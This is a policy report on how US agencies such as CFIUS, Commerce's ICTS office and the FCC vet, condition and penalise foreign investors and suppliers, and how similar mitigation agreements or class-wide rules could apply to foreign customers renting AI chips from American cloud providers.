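The Treasury is trying to speed up reviews by doing part of the work before there is a deal. It announced the Known Investor Program in May 2025 and has been piloting it with a confidential group of foreign investors who file often. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that officials expect to introduce the program in 2027.

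Investors fill in a longer questionnaire than they would for an ordinary filing. It covers everyone who holds more than 5 percent of the investor, how its board makes decisions, and its ties to foreign governments. Participation doesn't guarantee approval.

The Treasury Department published draft eligibility rules in February 2026. An investor would need to have submitted at least three deals in the past three years and to expect another within 12 months. CFIUS must have cleared at least one of the three, or told the parties that it couldn't reach a conclusion on the basis of a declaration. Some of the grounds for exclusion are:

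- a material misstatement to CFIUS or a material breach of a mitigation agreement in the past five years
- headquarters in an adversary country, such as China or Russia
- a stake of more than 10 percent, or a right to appoint a director, held by an adversary government
- a director or officer who is a national of an adversary country or mainly located there
- equipment from companies on certain US blacklists

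The last two are strict. They could exclude a British company with one Chinese director, or an otherwise unremarkable investor that uses Huawei equipment.

The program may not save much time. CSIS points out that it speeds up only the threat analysis, not the analysis of what the investor is buying. Frequent filers in good standing may already clear the threat analysis quickly, so some investors have asked for lower fees or a presumption of lower risk in return for the extra paperwork. Other investors could benefit more, because spending less time on familiar ones would leave officials more time for the rest.

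### Advance files on cloud customers

The idea would suit repeat cloud customers better than it suits investors. Each acquisition involves a different American business, which CFIUS has to analyze from scratch. A cloud customer that doubles its order usually rents more of the same kind of chip, often from the same provider. If officials had a current file on its owners and directors, they would mainly need to ask what the extra computing was for. This could save considerable time, since repeat reviews make up half of the estimated 500 cases a year at the November rule's threshold.

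The eligibility rules would need changes. A new committee would have no past filings to judge by, and a customer whose computing doubled once a year would need two years to build up three filings. Many AI companies also have senior staff from China, so the rule on officers could exclude a large share of legitimate customers. The Singapore start-up whose founder lives in Shenzhen would fail both that rule and the ownership limit, which bars any national of an adversary country from holding more than 25 percent.

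Export controls already have a stronger form of advance approval, the validated end-user authorization, which lets a named foreign company receive certain American goods without a separate license for each shipment. In September 2025, Commerce changed its policy and revoked authorizations for chip factories in China, although officials had trusted the factories' Korean and Taiwanese owners for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security now calls the arrangement with those companies a loophole.

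An advance approval for a cloud customer would therefore need an expiry date and a limit on the number of chips. For example, the committee might approve a company for up to 5,000 H100s for a year and require it to report any change in its owners or directors. Orders within the limit could go ahead in minutes, with only a notice from the provider, while larger orders would go back to the committee. Officials would still learn little about what the customer did with the chips, so this would work best for companies with a business that officials already understood.

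## Mitigation agreements: terms, monitoring and penalties

An approval that caps how many chips a customer may rent is a simple mitigation agreement. CFIUS and Team Telecom have negotiated far more complex ones with companies that operate in the United States. Their experience helps show which promises officials can check.

### How CFIUS negotiates an agreement

Once CFIUS has found that a deal poses a risk, the agencies leading the case propose terms. The law requires them to consider whether the terms are likely to work and whether the government can verify and monitor them over the long term, according to *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

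The companies reply with objections or proposed changes. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) explains that, since a rule change in November 2024, CFIUS can set a deadline of at least three business days for those replies. Another law firm, Covington (2026), reports that progress on timing has slowed or reversed in some cases since early 2026, especially those involving mitigation, partly because of the backlog from that year's long shutdown.

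The foreign buyer and the American business usually both sign the mitigation agreement. Seven agencies signed for the government in 2025. The Treasury then chooses which agencies will monitor the agreement, and since 2019 it has picked itself and at least one other department for every new one. An agreement binds only the companies that sign it and generally has no end date. Officials told GAO that ending one typically takes many months, partly because nobody has settled what evidence would justify doing so.

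### What companies promise

Most of the terms that matter for computing fall into five groups:

- **Access limits.** Only approved people may use certain systems or see certain data. One agreement required a security plan to keep a foreign parent company away from protected data.
- **Separated networks.** A company keeps sensitive information on a network that its foreign owner can't reach. The Treasury Department's *CFIUS Enforcement* page mentions a company that promised this and then failed to confine the information to that network.
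- **US-only storage.** Certain equipment and data stay in the country. A company may have to tell the government before it moves data elsewhere, and wait to see if officials object.
- **Approved security officers.** An employee inside the company enforces the agreement and reports violations. One agreement gave the company 14 days to nominate a US resident with American citizenship only, who could qualify for a Secret clearance.
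- **Outside audits.** The company hires and pays an auditor whom the agencies approve. One agreement required an initial audit and let the agencies demand another every year.

GAO read 19 agreements, which may not be typical. Of these, 17 required the company to hire particular staff, 16 gave the government a right to inspect, 11 required written policies, and 8 required an outside auditor or monitor.

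The security officer requirement is the hardest of these to apply to foreign cloud customers. A Singaporean company with no American office is unlikely to employ an American citizen who could get a clearance, and officials would have little leverage over anyone else it appointed. The cloud provider could employ the officer instead, since its staff control the machines.

### Fewer agreements, and the case against open-ended ones

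Most deals go through without conditions. In 2025, CFIUS used mitigation measures on 25 of 207 notices, or 12 percent. It cleared 15 of those 25 with a mitigation agreement, about 7 percent of all notices. Seven of the other ten involved deals that the parties abandoned, and the protections were meant mainly to last until the buyer had exited.

But old agreements pile up. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, compared with about five in 2000.

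In the America First Investment Policy of February 2025, the White House promised to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries. It said that agreements should in general consist of concrete actions that a company can complete within a specific time. A requirement to sell a sensitive subsidiary would meet that test, but an open-ended ban on a foreign owner's engineers entering a server room would not.

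The figures don't yet show much effect from the new policy. The share of notices with any mitigation measure fell from 18 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024, according to the National Law Review, and stayed there in 2025. Dechert notes that the 2024 fall came before the policy. CFIUS terminated 23 agreements in 2025, down from 25 in 2024, according to the law firm summary *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. And the agreement that let Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel gives the government a lasting say in the company.

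The law firm Freshfields thinks the policy's logic also applies to investors from friendly countries, and sees grounds for ending some existing agreements. Ending them seems right where the original risk has gone, for instance because the company no longer makes the sensitive product. But when the risk comes from who owns the business, it lasts as long as the ownership does, so a time limit would end the monitoring while the risk remained.

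Mitigation agreements for cloud customers would largely avoid this problem because the underlying contracts expire. A three-year rental needs a three-year agreement, and perhaps a few more years of record-keeping.

### Project Texas

The most ambitious agreement that CFIUS has considered was about data and software, and the government turned it down.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without filing with CFIUS. In August 2020, after a review, President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up its American operations. The company sued, and the two sides then put the case on hold to negotiate. ByteDance's draft of August 2022 ran to about 100 pages. The company called the plan Project Texas, after the home state of Oracle, the American cloud company that would do much of the work. It had four main parts:

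- A separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would run everything that touched American users' data. The government would have to approve its directors.
- Oracle would store the data in its American cloud and control who could reach it.
- Oracle would inspect the app's source code, build the app from the inspected code and send it to the app stores.
- Outside auditors and a monitor would report to the government, which could order TikTok to shut down in the United States for certain violations.

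TikTok started building the mitigation measures before it had a signed agreement, and says it spent more than $2 billion on them. In March 2023, officials told ByteDance that it would have to sell TikTok.

The government explained its reasons in court the following year. It didn't think anyone could check compliance. The source code ran to about two billion lines, and ByteDance's engineers in China kept changing it. Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. Some data on American users would still have gone to China. Officials also didn't trust ByteDance to act in good faith. In December 2022, the company had admitted that employees obtained data on American journalists while trying to trace leaks.

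TikTok replied that the government had stopped negotiating seriously without saying what was wrong with the draft, and that the power to shut down the app was a strong remedy. The first complaint may be fair. But the shutdown power was weaker than it looked, because officials could use it only if they discovered a violation, and their main objection to the draft was that they probably wouldn't discover violations.

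Congress settled the dispute in April 2024 with a law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted the government's judgment about the draft, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law. President Trump put off enforcing it for a year while his officials arranged a sale. In January 2026, a new joint venture took over the American app's data security and content moderation. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each own 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent.

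Many of the technical controls remained, with Oracle still storing the data and the joint venture responsible for reviewing the code. The main change was in ownership, as ByteDance no longer controlled the company running them.

A cloud customer's software raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it changes constantly and the customer has good commercial reasons to keep it private. An agreement that relied on officials reading the code would probably fail in the same way, so agreements should rely where possible on what the provider already measures.

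### Microsoft and G42

The assurances Microsoft and G42 gave on AI chips in the Gulf are closer to what a cloud agreement would need. G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose past ties to Chinese firms, including Huawei, worried American officials. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and take a seat on its board, and that G42 would run its services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed what they described as a binding agreement, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments about security and the responsible use of AI. By then, G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

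Microsoft and G42 haven't published the full text of their agreement. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it wouldn't depend on courts in the Emirates. A private company therefore enforces promises that matter mainly to the US government. This is convenient for officials, but Microsoft also invests in G42 and supplies it, which gives it commercial reasons to overlook a breach.

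Commerce had its own leverage because the chips needed export licenses. The license it approved in late 2024 reportedly required Microsoft to keep certain people out of the data center, including anyone working for an organization headquartered in China. Microsoft says it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the Emirates under licenses from the Biden administration. In September 2025, it got licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400, under updated safeguards. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the total would be about 409 million, or 34 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

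There is no public evidence of a breach, but with the text and any inspection results unpublished, outsiders wouldn't necessarily know of one.

The biggest difference from Project Texas is that Microsoft runs its own cloud in the Emirates and can refuse a user directly. Under Project Texas, ByteDance would have kept writing the software that worried officials, with Oracle checking it. A foreign company that rents chips in Virginia is in much the same position as a user of Microsoft's cloud in Abu Dhabi, except that American courts have jurisdiction over the data center.

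### Who checks that companies comply

The monitoring agencies read the companies' reports, talk to security officers and auditors, and visit company sites. There they interview executives and ordinary staff, inspect records, and test the controls on doors and computer systems. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Army chemists.

The agencies made 43 of these visits in 2023 and 79 in 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), but only 40 in 2025. Visiting every company once would take about three years at the 2024 pace and nearly six at the 2025 pace. The agencies don't spread visits evenly, and a company that simply promised to keep making some component may never need one. But Treasury officials told GAO that visits should generally happen at least once a year.

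The law firm Pillsbury (2026) attributes the drop in enforcement activity more to staff shortages during the funding lapses than to a change of policy. The shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, or 12 percent of the year, which would account for about nine of the 39 missing visits. Other staff losses may explain some of the rest. The news service MLex (2026) links the decline to the administration's dislike of long-term agreements and suggests companies could face less scrutiny.

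GAO had found the system overstretched even before this. Its main findings from 2024 were:

- Defense Department case officers each handled about 27 agreements, when the target was no more than 15.
- The Treasury visited many companies about once every three years.
- The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead on agreements in its own field because it lacked staff.
- CFIUS had no written process for agreeing on penalties, and officials said this delayed action against violations.
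- The agencies recorded violations differently, so the Treasury had trouble counting them.

The Treasury accepted all five of GAO's recommendations, and CFIUS now has a shared case management system for monitoring and enforcement. The staffing problem is harder to fix because the Treasury can't tell other departments whom to hire. A cloud committee would have the same weakness unless Congress gave it its own budget.

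### T-Mobile and the other penalties

When a monitoring agency finds a violation, it usually starts by agreeing with the company on a plan to fix it. It may also send a letter that records the violation without imposing a fine. Treasury says these letters generally go to first-time offenders who made a limited mistake and did no harm. One went to a company that had failed to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property. A fine requires the agreement of the whole Committee.

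CFIUS imposed only two penalties between 1975 and 2022, of $1 million and $750,000. It then imposed three in 2023 and five in 2024. The largest by far was T-Mobile's.

T-Mobile signed its mitigation agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint, because Germany's Deutsche Telekom would control the combined company. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data and didn't report some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS concluded that these violations had harmed national security. T-Mobile attributed them to technical problems while it was combining the two networks, and said that the information came from a small number of law enforcement requests and never left the law enforcement community. It paid a $60 million penalty in 2024, three years after the violations ended.

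T-Mobile's penalty accounts for about two thirds of the total value of the penalties CFIUS has made public. It equaled only about seven hours of the company's revenue, so the publicity may have mattered more than the money.

Some of the smaller cases are more informative about how companies breach their agreements. One company's majority shareholders removed all of its independent directors, which left the post of security director vacant and cost the company $8.5 million. Another company paid $990,000 for twice failing to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website. An official can check a website remotely but may not learn that a board seat is empty until someone reports it.

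CFIUS disclosed no penalties for 2025, though Pillsbury warns that this doesn't prove there were none. Since a rule change in November 2024, CFIUS can fine a company up to $5 million per violation or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was previously $250,000.

### The suit to enforce a divestment order

A company can also disobey a presidential order. In 2020, the Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, a California company that sells control-room video displays to customers including the US military. Suirui didn't file with CFIUS, and CFIUS didn't ask for a notice until 2024. On July 8, 2025, President Trump prohibited the purchase and gave Suirui 120 days to sell. Suirui missed both that deadline and the extended one CFIUS gave it.

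The Justice Department sued on February 9, 2026. It said this was its first request for a court to enforce a presidential order under the CFIUS statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms. It also argued that CFIUS had given it only a summary of the unclassified evidence, not the access *Ralls* required. The judge let Suirui raise that defense but found that CFIUS had disclosed enough. On May 26, the judge transferred control of Jupiter to a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court, while the case continues.

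It took 322 days from the President's order to remove Suirui from control of Jupiter, whereas a cloud provider could cut off a customer the same day. But the court could act against Suirui only because Jupiter was in the United States. A foreign cloud customer may have nothing there except stored data and a prepaid balance, so a fine would be hard to collect once the customer had left.

### Team Telecom and Marlink

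Team Telecom's agreements are enforced through FCC licenses. The Justice Department negotiates a letter of agreement with the applicant. Team Telecom then tells the FCC that it has no objection, provided that compliance with the letter is a condition of the license. If the FCC agrees, a company that breaches the letter also violates its license, and the FCC can fine it or end its authorization.

For years the FCC used only the most drastic of these powers. It revoked China Telecom's licenses in 2021, partly because the company had broken its commitments. The FCC first settled a case over a breached Team Telecom agreement on January 8, 2026, according to White & Case's *FCC announces first-ever Team Telecom enforcement* (2026).

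Marlink, a satellite communications provider in Houston with a parent in Luxembourg, promised in May 2022 to notify the Justice Department at least 30 days before letting any foreign employee use its American infrastructure or see certain customer records. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Marlink, Inc.* (2026), Marlink notified the department about several foreign employees in May 2024. The department looked into the request, concluded that some of them already had access, and referred the case to the FCC a year later.

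The FCC found that 303 foreign employees had access and that Marlink hadn't submitted 186 of them for vetting. It blamed an inadequate manual screening procedure. The Justice Department later approved all 186. Marlink paid $175,000, or about $940 per unsubmitted employee, and accepted three years of reporting to the FCC.

Since every employee passed, the breach may have done no harm, and the small payment seems reasonable. But for up to two years the department didn't know who had access, and it found out because Marlink wrote to it. If one of the 186 employees had been a spy, the agreement would have done nothing to stop them.

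In June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the FCC may issue fines without a jury, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The Court reasoned that a fine is only a statement of the FCC's view and that the company doesn't have to pay right away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). A company can therefore refuse to pay and make the government sue. The threat of losing a license is probably still a stronger incentive than a fine, but it wouldn't apply to foreign cloud customers, who have no license.

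### Terms for a cloud agreement

Officials currently have few options between letting a large order go ahead and discouraging it. Oracle came under pressure and called off a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent, according to Law360's *Oracle Scraps $7B China Chip Deal Under Pressure, And More*. A mitigation agreement might have let the deal go ahead with conditions, if officials thought any conditions could make Tencent an acceptable customer.

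A workable agreement for the Singapore company that wants 16,000 H100s in Virginia for three years, at a cost of about $840 million, would need at least five terms.

**Permitted use.** The customer may train and run only the models it describes in an annex, and must ask before starting another large one. It may not work for military or intelligence agencies or develop tools for cyberattacks. The provider can often tell training from running a finished model by the chips' power use and the traffic between them. To find out who a model is for, an inspector would have to read the training plans, interview the engineers and compare their answers with the provider's records.

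**Compute ceiling.** The customer may use at most 16,000 H100s at once. The agreement also states this limit as 253 million TPP, so that switching to newer chips doesn't raise it. The agreement should also limit chip-hours. Running all 16,000 chips around the clock for a quarter uses about 35 million chip-hours. If the customer's stated project needs only 20 million, the agreement can set the limit at 20 million, and the customer would have to explain any increase. The provider can enforce both limits automatically, but it can't see what the customer rents elsewhere, so the monitoring agency would have to compare records across the industry.

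**Logging.** The provider records who logged in and from where, which chips each job used and for how long, and how much data left the data center. It doesn't record the contents. The amount of data leaving matters because a customer can copy out a finished model quickly. DeepSeek's V3 takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about ten minutes. The provider could hold any transfer that size until the customer had given notice. A customer could still send the model out in small pieces over several weeks, but the logs would show the total.

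**Resale ban.** The customer may not rent the chips to anyone else or let companies outside a named list use them. It may sell access to a finished model, such as a chatbot, because banning that would rule out most AI businesses. Logins from unexpected places would reveal a careless reseller, but if a reseller routed its clients through its own servers, the provider would see only one customer. Finding those clients would require someone who can examine the company's contracts and bank records.

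Enforcement can be slow. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive around June 2025. Commerce didn't blacklist the company until November 2026, an action also covered in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026). An American inspector would probably need the host government's cooperation in most countries, so the agreement should make the customer's consent to inspections a condition of service.

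Under a shutoff term, the provider suspends the account within an hour of an order from the monitoring agency and preserves the data for investigators. One agency should be able to give that order alone, with the others reviewing it within a few days, because an hour is too short to reach a consensus. The provider can test the shutoff before the service starts. The shutoff is useful only if the order comes before the customer downloads the model, so it depends on the logs giving enough warning.

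| Term | What the provider can check | What needs an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Whether a job looks like training | What the model is for, and who will get it |
| Compute ceiling | Chips and chip-hours on its own service | Rentals from other providers |
| Logging | Logins, jobs and volume of data leaving | Whether the provider's records are complete |
| Resale ban | Unusual logins | Contracts, payments and hidden clients |
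| Shutoff | Whether the account is off | Whether copies of the model exist elsewhere |

The provider should sign the agreement as well as the customer, because it has assets and staff in the United States that a court can reach. But the provider would be monitoring a customer whose contract is worth $840 million, so an outside auditor should check the provider's logs, and the provider should face penalties if it fails to report a violation. The customer could also post a deposit, so that the government wouldn't have to collect penalties abroad. A deposit of ten percent of the contract, or $84 million, would exceed T-Mobile's fine.

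Monitoring the roughly 20 customers at this scale would be manageable. It would take two officers at the Defense Department's target of 15 agreements per case officer, and inspecting each customer once a year would take half as many visits as CFIUS made in 2025. Covering all 250 customers above the November rule's threshold would take 17 officers and more than six times as many visits as CFIUS made that year. Most of those customers' agreements would have to be limited to the ceiling, the logs and the shutoff, which the provider can run with only an occasional audit.

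## Commerce's supply-chain office: case reviews, class-wide bans and shelved measures

The government could ban a whole class of customers instead of negotiating and monitoring hundreds of agreements. Commerce's ICTS office has a similar power over technology suppliers. It can review one supplier at a time or write a rule for an entire class of products. By January 2025 the office had completed one ban of each kind, and it doesn't appear to have completed any since.

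### How a case review works

The current procedures, which Commerce published in the Federal Register in December 2024, took effect the following February. The ICTS office first gathers evidence, by subpoena if necessary. The Secretary then assesses whether the rules cover the type of technology, whether the supplier has the required link to a foreign adversary, and whether the risk is undue or unacceptable. If the answer to all three is yes, the case goes through these steps:

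| Step | Who acts | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and assessment | ICTS office and the Secretary | No limit |
| Comments on the assessment | Other agencies | 21 |
| Advance notice of the Initial Determination, which proposes a ban or conditions | The Secretary, to other agencies | At least 21 |
| Reply to the Initial Determination | The company | 30, plus up to 30 more |
| Objections to the proposed Final Determination | Other agencies | 14 |
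| Final Determination | The Secretary | 180 from the day the company receives the Initial Determination |

The Secretary can extend the last deadline without anyone's agreement, and can depart from the procedures if following all of them would probably cause unusual and extraordinary harm to national security.

Other agencies have less influence than they do in CFIUS. The Secretary must seek their concurrence in the final decision, but silence counts as agreement, and an objection has to come from an agency's deputy head or someone more senior. The rules don't set out what happens after an objection, so presumably the Secretary can go ahead anyway. Some commenters asked for a vote among the agencies, with disagreements going to the President, but Commerce didn't adopt that idea.

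The company can't get a license or clearance in advance, and it can't appeal within Commerce, which thought an appeal was unnecessary because the company can answer the Initial Determination. A favorable decision offers less protection than CFIUS's safe harbor, since the Secretary may later review related transactions. That would be hard on a supplier planning a large investment, but it would suit the vetting of a cloud customer whose use keeps changing.

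### Kaspersky: 1,024 days

The office's only published ban from a case review concerns Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives the dates:

- August 25, 2021: the Justice Department referred the case to Commerce.
- May 25, 2022: Commerce sent Kaspersky a subpoena, 273 days later.
- October 5, 2023: Kaspersky received the Initial Determination, after another 498 days.
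- June 14, 2024: the Secretary signed the ban, after another 253 days.

The total is 1,024 days, or almost three years. Under the current rules, the first 771 days wouldn't count toward any deadline, and the last stage would have needed a 73-day extension. Under an earlier version of the rules, the 180 days began when Commerce accepted a referral. Commerce changed this because companies found the starting point unclear, but the change also left the longest part of the process without a deadline.

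Kaspersky could keep selling its software until the ban on new contracts began on July 20, 2024, and it had to stop sending updates to American customers on September 29. Sherman (2026) points out in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* that the federal government had barred Kaspersky from federal systems in 2017.

The published decision relies on what Kaspersky could do, rather than on a proven case of sabotage. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer. Russian law requires companies to help the security services, and Kaspersky didn't dispute that the law applied to it. The bureau concluded that Russia could use the software to steal data, install malicious code or withhold updates from chosen customers.

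Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing and to add several technical safeguards. The bureau replied that employees in Russia would still have access and that the software was mostly designed outside the United States. It also objected that none of the technical measures would be "completely effective", a standard that many CFIUS mitigation agreements would probably fail.

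### The connected vehicle rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Small Entity Compliance Guide for the Securing the ICTS Supply Chain* distinguishes case reviews from rules for a sector or class of products. For a class-wide rule, Commerce asks the public for information, proposes a text, takes comments and publishes a final version. Companies then work out for themselves whether the rule applies.

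Commerce has finished one class-wide ban, which covers passenger vehicles. It bars the import or sale of vehicles with certain communications or self-driving technology from companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025). Manufacturers with those ties can't sell new cars with this technology even if they build them in the United States. The fear is that a foreign government could collect data on drivers or take control of cars remotely.

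Commerce published its first notice on March 1, 2024, and announced the final rule 319 days later, on January 14, 2025. The rule covers a whole industry in two countries, yet it took less than a third of the time Commerce spent on Kaspersky. But its restrictions take much longer to start. Those on software begin with model year 2027 and most of those on hardware with model year 2030, whereas Kaspersky had to shut down its banned services within 107 days of the decision.

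The rule also allows exceptions. Commerce can issue general authorizations for low-risk types of transaction, and a company can apply for its own authorization or ask whether the rule covers a planned sale. Some importers and manufacturers must certify each year that they comply.

Commerce planned a separate rule for trucks and buses. It also asked for comments on drones in January 2025, but hasn't completed either rule.

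### Why the office turned to whole classes

One case decision and one class-wide rule are too few to show a trend, but the office's unfinished work is more informative. It covered trucks, buses and drones and, according to Law360, included an autumn 2024 plan to regulate cloud computing and data center products. In 2024 the office listed 16 areas of technology as priorities. It was still working on bans on particular companies, but most of its ambitious projects covered classes of products.

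Commerce gave a likely reason in its 2024 procedures. Much of the risk comes from who designs or supplies a product, regardless of who buys it. Reviewing Kaspersky's American customers one by one would make little sense, so even that "case" ended in a ban covering all of them, as well as other companies' products containing Kaspersky's code. A class-wide rule also covers the company that might take Kaspersky's place. At almost three years per supplier, the office could never have reviewed the car industry company by company.

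### The departures and the shelved measures of 2026

On its first day, the second Trump administration told Commerce to consider extending these controls to more connected products, but it then halted the drone rule.

On January 23, 2026, as Sherman recounts, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had pushed out two key officials in the ICTS office. One was its head. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report in February that a political appointee with experience at the office would take over. Reuters also reported, from unnamed sources, that the administration had shelved five measures before a planned meeting between President Trump and President Xi:

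- a ban on China Telecom's remaining operations in the United States
- restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for American data centers
- a ban on sales of routers by TP-Link, a California company spun off from a Chinese one
- a ban on the American internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile
- a ban on sales of Chinese electric trucks and buses

Two of the sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had already been slow to advance the measures during 2025, saying he needed support from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the White House. After Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in October 2025, the office's leaders reportedly told staff to "focus on Iran and Russia".

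The White House didn't give Reuters a reason. Commerce said only that it was using its powers against the risks of foreign technology and would keep doing so. The best available explanation comes from Wendy Cutler, a former US trade official. China had agreed in the truce to delay restrictions on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and saw new technology controls as a breach of the calmer relationship. In Cutler's view, the threat of new restrictions "ties the president's hands". Rare earths also go into American weapons, so a president could reasonably accept some risk in data centers to maintain the supply.

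Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, replied that the administration was trying to escape one kind of Chinese leverage while letting others grow in telecoms, data centers and electric vehicles. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers accused the White House of sidelining officials who worked on Chinese technology.

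The critics are most persuasive about equipment that stays in place for years. American data center capacity may more than double by 2030, and whatever operators install now will be expensive to remove. Sherman cites rural phone companies that still had Huawei and ZTE equipment years into a government program to replace it. With cloud customers, the lasting harm from waiting would come from the models they had already downloaded.

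### The FCC takes over

While Commerce held back, the FCC acted on some of the same products through its Covered List of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices emit radio waves, so they need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them. New models on the list can't get that authorization (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026).

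The FCC can add a product only after a decision from Congress, from Commerce under the ICTS order, from a national security agency, or from a group of agencies with suitable expertise. For drones and routers, it relied on a group the White House convened, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026).

The FCC used to list mainly named companies. Since December 2025 it has listed whole categories of foreign-made products:

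- drones and their critical components, in December 2025
- consumer routers, in March 2026
- power inverters and advanced robots, in July 2026

The FCC added the routers to its Covered List on March 23, less than six weeks after news broke of the shelved TP-Link ban and before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. The trade truce therefore can't fully explain why Commerce stopped. The FCC's listing may have been easier to accept because it covered routers from every foreign country rather than singling out China. Law360 also mentions turmoil at BIS and speculation among lawyers that the ICTS office was working too slowly. *Tip of the Spear* (2026), by Goel, Inman and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the Covered List as fast, flexible and hard to undo in court.

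This speed has drawbacks. The ban covers routers that an American company assembles in Taiwan as well as those from a Chinese state company. The FCC also had to narrow its listing of power inverters after the Defense Department decided that those eligible for a certain American manufacturing tax credit weren't a security risk after all (FCC, 2026). CCIA (2026), a trade group for computer and communications companies, estimates that the year's actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years. Its members would bear some of that cost, so the estimate may be high.

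Companies can apply to the Defense Department or Homeland Security for a conditional approval of up to 18 months. For routers, they have to disclose every owner with a stake of at least 5 percent, list the parts and where they come from, and present a plan to move production to the United States. The production plan has more to do with industrial policy than with whether a router is safe.

### Where the data center measure stands now

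No class-wide ban on Chinese equipment in American data centers appears to be in force in December 2026. Commerce listed a rule on data center networking equipment in its spring 2025 agenda but seems never to have issued it.

Hendel and Desrochers (2026) report in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* that in August 2026 the administration considered using the Covered List for part of the job. The target was optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over fiber. AI clusters need enormous numbers of them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, Chinese companies make about two thirds of the world's supply, so Amazon, Microsoft and other American cloud companies would bear much of the cost of a ban.

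Lee and Cheng (2026) report in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* that by mid-September the FCC had tightened its rules on devices with certain components from listed companies but left out Chinese transceivers. Microsoft has lobbied against a ban on them, and an industry group warned that one could halt data center construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. The FCC could still add transceivers later.

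The FCC has gone further on who may operate data centers. Law360 describes a proposal to stop certain listed companies from running them in the United States and to bar American carriers from connecting their networks to those of listed companies. This could achieve part of what Commerce had planned for China Telecom. But the FCC may be exceeding its powers, and a House committee that supports stronger action concluded in August that FCC rules alone couldn't stop the threat.

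### A class-wide rule for cloud customers

A class-wide rule for the cloud might bar customers from country X from renting more than amount Y. The November 2026 rule on remote access is similar for data centers abroad, but it requires a license instead of imposing a ban. Providers could apply a class-wide ban in minutes, and customers headquartered in the same place would get the same answer for the same order.

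The ICTS office probably couldn't use its main power to issue a rule on American cloud services for foreign customers. That power covers suppliers linked to adversaries, and Commerce confirmed in 2024 that "importation" under it doesn't include exports. Such a rule would have to rely on export controls, the unfinished customer identification rules or a new law.

The argument that led the office to class-wide rules is also weaker here. A car with insecure Chinese software has the same flaw whoever drives it. The chips in a Virginia data center are the same for everyone, and the risk depends on who is renting them and why. A rule based on country and size would therefore make two kinds of error:

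- It would let front companies through. A carmaker can't easily disguise who wrote its software, but a customer can set up a company in Singapore within days. The FCC had a similar problem with suppliers, and in July 2026 it listed an American company over alleged links to China.
- It would stop harmless users. A Shanghai hospital group that wanted to train a model on X-rays would get the same refusal as a weapons laboratory.

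Annual certifications like those for cars would help a little with front companies, since lying on one can bring penalties. Harmless users would need to be able to apply for exemptions, and somebody would have to review the applications. The November rule may have disrupted the business of roughly 63 customers. If half of them applied, reviewing about 30 cases at 400 hours each would take about seven full-time staff. The FCC's 18-month limit on conditional approvals would be worth copying, though it is rather long for a customer whose computing doubles every year.

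### Would a committee set up by statute hold out better?

The Commerce Secretary can legally ban a product even if other departments object. But if the Secretary doesn't want to act, no other department can issue the ban under the same power. Commerce apparently shelved five measures at once because of trade talks. It didn't have to publish a decision or give reasons, and the public found out from unnamed sources.

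A committee with its own statute would have more members who could press a case, and deadlines that a president couldn't change by order. The best evidence that a statute can help comes from drones. According to Mondaq, the defense act for 2025 required the FCC to list the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel by December 23, 2025, unless a national security agency decided otherwise. The FCC acted on December 22, during the truce, and went further by listing all foreign-made drones. Commerce, which had no such deadline, never finished its own drone rule.

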